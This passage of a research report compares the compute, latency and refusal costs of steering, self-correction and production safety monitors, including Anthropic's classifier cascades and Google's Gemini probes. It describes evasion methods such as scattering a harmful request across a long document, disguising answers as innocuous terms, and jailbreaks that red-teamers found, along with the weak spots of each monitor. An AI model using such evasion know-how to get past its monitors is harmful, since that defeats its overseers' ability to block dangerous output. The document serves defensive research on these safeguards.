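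On the ToxiGen prompts, the average time rose by 60% to 3.2 seconds. A longer length limit could explain much of this increase, since Surana and colleagues had also raised the limit from 20 tokens to 30. If the continuations used the full limit, the extra length alone would bring the time to 3.0 seconds. The team suggests that DExperts does more work on difficult prompts, but it does the same calculations for every token.

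TIDE is slower than RAD because it generates many continuations before it settles on one. Saglam and Kalogerias measured these times per prompt, in seconds, on the challenging prompts:

| Model | TIDE, mean | TIDE, median | RAD (steering strength 75), mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 8.99 | 3.25 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.93 | 1.96 | 1.16 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 4.54 | 2.25 | 1.17 |
| GPT-2 Large | 4.42 | 1.63 | 0.61 |

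The reported difference, roughly 9 seconds versus 1 second, applies only to the Llama average. Half of the Llama prompts took 3.25 seconds or less, but a few very toxic ones raised the mean.

The times also understate the computation. On Llama, TIDE needed an average of 3.15 rounds with 17 continuations each, or about 54 continuations per prompt. The program generates each round's continuations in parallel, which reduces the time but not the computation. The Perspective API must then score every continuation. Its free tier allowed one request per second, according to Surana and colleagues, so scoring 54 texts would have taken almost a minute. Jigsaw gave Saglam and Kalogerias a higher quota.

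Self-correction raises running costs mainly by adding tokens. Bell and colleagues counted the average tokens per answer for GPT-4.1 Mini, with a baseline that already had the principles in its prompt.

| Constitution | Method | Tokens | Relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve unusual principles | Baseline | 742 | 1.0 |
| | Reflect | 3,717 | 5.0 |
| | Adapted Self-Refine, one round | 7,277 | 9.8 |
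| | Adapted Self-Refine, to completion | 20,744 | 28.0 |
| Helpful, honest, harmless | Baseline | 159 | 1.0 |
| | Reflect | 591 | 3.7 |
| | Adapted Self-Refine, one round | 4,502 | 28.2 |
| | Adapted Self-Refine, to completion | 9,267 | 58.2 |

The factor of 58 is high partly because the baseline was short. In absolute terms, Self-Refine used fewer than half as many tokens there as on the twelve unusual principles.

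How much these extra tokens help depends on how often the first answer needs correcting. On the twelve principles, Reflect used about 5,800 extra tokens for each violation it removed. On the plain constitution, which the model rarely violated, it used about 216,000, and the improvement may have been due to chance. Reflect also delays the start of the reply, because the program cannot show the user a draft until the model has finished and scored it.

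DSCD, which combines predictions from several layers of the model, needs no extra text or second model. Dong and colleagues report that adding it to DPO-trained models raised response time from 66.82 to 70.89 seconds on Llama 2-7B and from 74.94 to 105.62 seconds on Qwen2-7B. They call the added delay insignificant, which is fair for the 6% increase on Llama but not for the 41% increase on Qwen.

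Differences in answer length may distort these times. Supervised fine-tuning halved Llama's response time without changing the model's size, probably because the fine-tuned model wrote shorter answers. On the untreated Llama model, DSCD reduced the time by 14% in one table and increased it by 6% in another. Time per token would have been a better measure.

Steering vectors and adapters add little computation to each answer. A steering vector requires one addition per entry in the activations, and an operator who keeps a LoRA at a fixed strength can merge it into the weights so that it adds no computation. The abridged constitution that Lowet and Kurzeja tested as a prompt takes up about 7,700 tokens in every conversation. A server can cache the processed prompt, but it still occupies memory and part of the context.

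### A break-even example

Suppose that training a model to be less harmful costs 200 GPU-hours and adds nothing to later answers, while steering costs nothing in advance but adds 1 GPU-hour per million tokens. (All the figures in this example are invented.) The two costs are equal at

200 GPU-hours ÷ 1 GPU-hour per million tokens = 200 million tokens

Steering is cheaper than training until a service has generated 200 million tokens. A service that gives 10,000 answers a day, averaging 500 tokens each, reaches that break-even point after 40 days.

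Other assumptions can change the break-even point greatly. If the developer needs ten training runs to find good settings, training takes 2,000 GPU-hours and the break-even point rises to 2 billion tokens. If a lightweight detector switches steering on for only 5% of tokens, the point rises from 200 million to 4 billion. If the developer replaces the model every 30 days and has to train each new one, steering continues to use less compute than training, at 150 GPU-hours per model compared with 200.

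The example assumes that both methods reduce harm equally, which the direct comparisons have not shown. It also leaves out delay, which can matter more than computing costs in a live conversation.

### Written principles in deployed assistants

Anthropic and OpenAI both train their assistants on written principles. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, which Lowet and Kurzeja used for their adapters, is 84 pages long. OpenAI developed deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety policies before it answers. Lowet and Kurzeja group it with Constitutional AI because both train models on reasoning grounded in written principles.

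Deliberative alignment requires training only once, but the model uses extra tokens whenever it reasons this way. Reflect prompts the model to reason similarly without any training, so the prompt has to include the principles each time.

The laboratories do not rely on training alone. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, argue that current methods of training models to refuse are not robust enough against misuse. Google DeepMind therefore also monitors requests to its Gemini models. A second, equally capable language model could do this but might double the cost of the service. Much recent work has gone into making such monitoring cheaper.

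### Anthropic's classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's first system. One classifier checked the user's input and another checked the model's output as the model generated it. Anthropic trained both on synthetic examples produced from a constitution, which in this case listed harmful and permitted kinds of content. The system added 23% to the computation and refused 0.38% of production traffic.

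Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found two weaknesses in this design. Attackers could scatter a harmful request across a long document and have the model reassemble it. They could also have the model disguise its answer, for example by calling chemicals "food flavorings", so that the output looked innocent to a classifier that had not seen the request. The new system therefore judges each answer together with the conversation that led to it. It works in three steps:

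1. A linear probe calculates a harm score from the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as it writes. The program smooths the score over neighbouring tokens, so a single unusual token rarely triggers an alarm.
2. If the score passes a threshold, the program sends the exchange to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5.
3. The program combines the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier, and blocks the answer if the result is too high.

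The probe adds little computation because it uses activations the model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token. Running a separate 4-billion-parameter model needs about 8 billion operations per token.

An intermediate version used a small classifier for the first step, with about a third of the compute of the larger one. It checked all traffic and passed on about 10%, so the total compute was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times that of running the larger classifier on everything. The probe uses almost no compute and passed on 5.5%, for a total of about 0.055, which accounts for the eightfold reduction between the last two rows of the table.

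| System | Computation, relative to the previous generation | Red-team attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Refusals of production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

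The new system would add about 0.8% to the cost of running the assistant, assuming the previous generation still added 23%. This estimate is rough because the two systems protected different Claude models.

Cunningham and colleagues compare the new refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but their table gives 0.073% for the previous generation. Refusals fell by only about a third from that generation to the new one. The 0.05% comes from a month-long shadow deployment, in which a system scores real traffic without acting on it. It amounts to 500 refusals per million requests, some of which may have been justified.

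A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one. No attack got answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. These counts are too small to rank the systems reliably. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but would produce one or none about 12% of the time.

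Expert red-teamers working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks that the programme had missed. These worked against the version with two classifiers, but finding them took considerable effort and automated tools.

According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI also uses two stages. A fast classifier first identifies the topic, for example whether a text concerns biology, and a second classifier that takes more compute checks only the texts on sensitive topics. Anthropic's first stage detects jailbreak attempts instead.

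### Google's probes

Kramár and colleagues built probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes use Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations on the user's input alone. These requests are hard to detect because defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers. They report that their findings informed the probes Google now uses in public versions of Gemini.

The main difficulty was long prompts. A simple probe averages its score over all tokens, so a short harmful request barely changes the score when it is surrounded by hundreds of thousands of tokens of harmless code. The improved probe averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. Training on long prompts was another solution, but it cost 22 times as much. The table compares the two probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a judge.

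| Test set | Simple probe | Improved probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless prompts flagged** | | | |
| Ordinary coding requests | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Questions about security | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Very long coding requests | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| **Attacks missed** | | | |
| Short requests | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Requests inside very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
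| Conversations that turn harmful | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Requests rewritten as stories | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The improved probe came close to Flash on a weighted average of these errors, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Kramár and colleagues chose the weights to protect ordinary users, so a false alarm on an ordinary request counts ten times as much as a missed attack and 25 times as much as a false alarm on a harmless security question.

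Even a low false-alarm rate is a problem when attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of every million prompts are attacks (an invented figure). At the rates for ordinary coding requests and short attacks, the improved probe would catch about 91 attacks and flag about 7,000 harmless prompts. Blocking every flagged prompt would stop about 77 harmless requests for each attack.

A check that takes more computation can sort out the doubtful cases. Kramár and colleagues relied on the probe when its score was clearly low or high and used Flash for the rest. Using Flash on about 8% of prompts gave a lower error than using either the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of error were wide. However, they acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence.

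### Blocking and steering

These production systems use some of the same information as activation steering, but their monitoring probes only calculate a score from the activations and don't change them. If the score is low, the user gets the same answer the model would have written without the probe, whereas steering without a gate also changes harmless answers.

Wrongly blocked answers are also easier to detect than steering errors. The user loses the whole answer when a classifier blocks it by mistake, but the operator can count and review these cases. Steering errors may only make an answer vaguer or less accurate, which is harder to notice. A laboratory that needs predictable behaviour across millions of conversations therefore has a practical reason to prefer blocking.

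None of these accounts from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google describes steering token probabilities or activations in a production system. Cunningham and colleagues list using classifier signals during sampling as future work. Lowet and Kurzeja propose their adapters for companies that offer models through an online service, but do not report that any company uses them. They add that safeguards that steer a model away from danger without ending the conversation have been hard to make robust. A laboratory could still use steering without disclosing it.

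Lowet and Kurzeja suggest combining detection and steering by using a monitor to control when an adapter is strengthened. A false alarm would then not have to end the conversation.

### Why production reports cannot isolate one safeguard

An attack on a deployed assistant has to get past both the model's training and any classifiers around it, so the overall success rate of attacks doesn't show how much each defence contributes. For example, one in 1,000 attacks succeeds if training stops 90% of them and a classifier stops 99% of the rest, but also if training stops 99% and the classifier stops 90% of the rest.

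Classifiers can also reduce the harm from attacks they fail to detect, because attackers often have to use strange formats to get past them, and these formats make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions under two such attacks, and its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other.

Successive systems are also hard to compare because more than the classifier changed. Anthropic's previous system protected Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two versions protected Claude Opus 4, and the final one protected Claude Sonnet 4.5. The target questions and the rewards for red-teamers changed too. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the classifier matters more than the protected model, but these tests cannot confirm that.

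Refusal rates are incomplete for a similar reason. The 0.05% figure includes only answers that the classifier system would block, not requests that Claude itself declines. The rate at which users have harmless requests refused depends on both.

Cunningham and colleagues tested the classifiers separately on a fixed collection of about 7,000 red-team exchanges. After they removed refusals, their best probe missed about 1.4% of the harmful answers. This test isolates the probe's contribution on known attacks, but the attackers had no chance to adapt to the probe. To measure each safeguard's contribution under realistic conditions, a laboratory would have to switch the safeguards off one at a time on the same model and let attackers adapt to every version.
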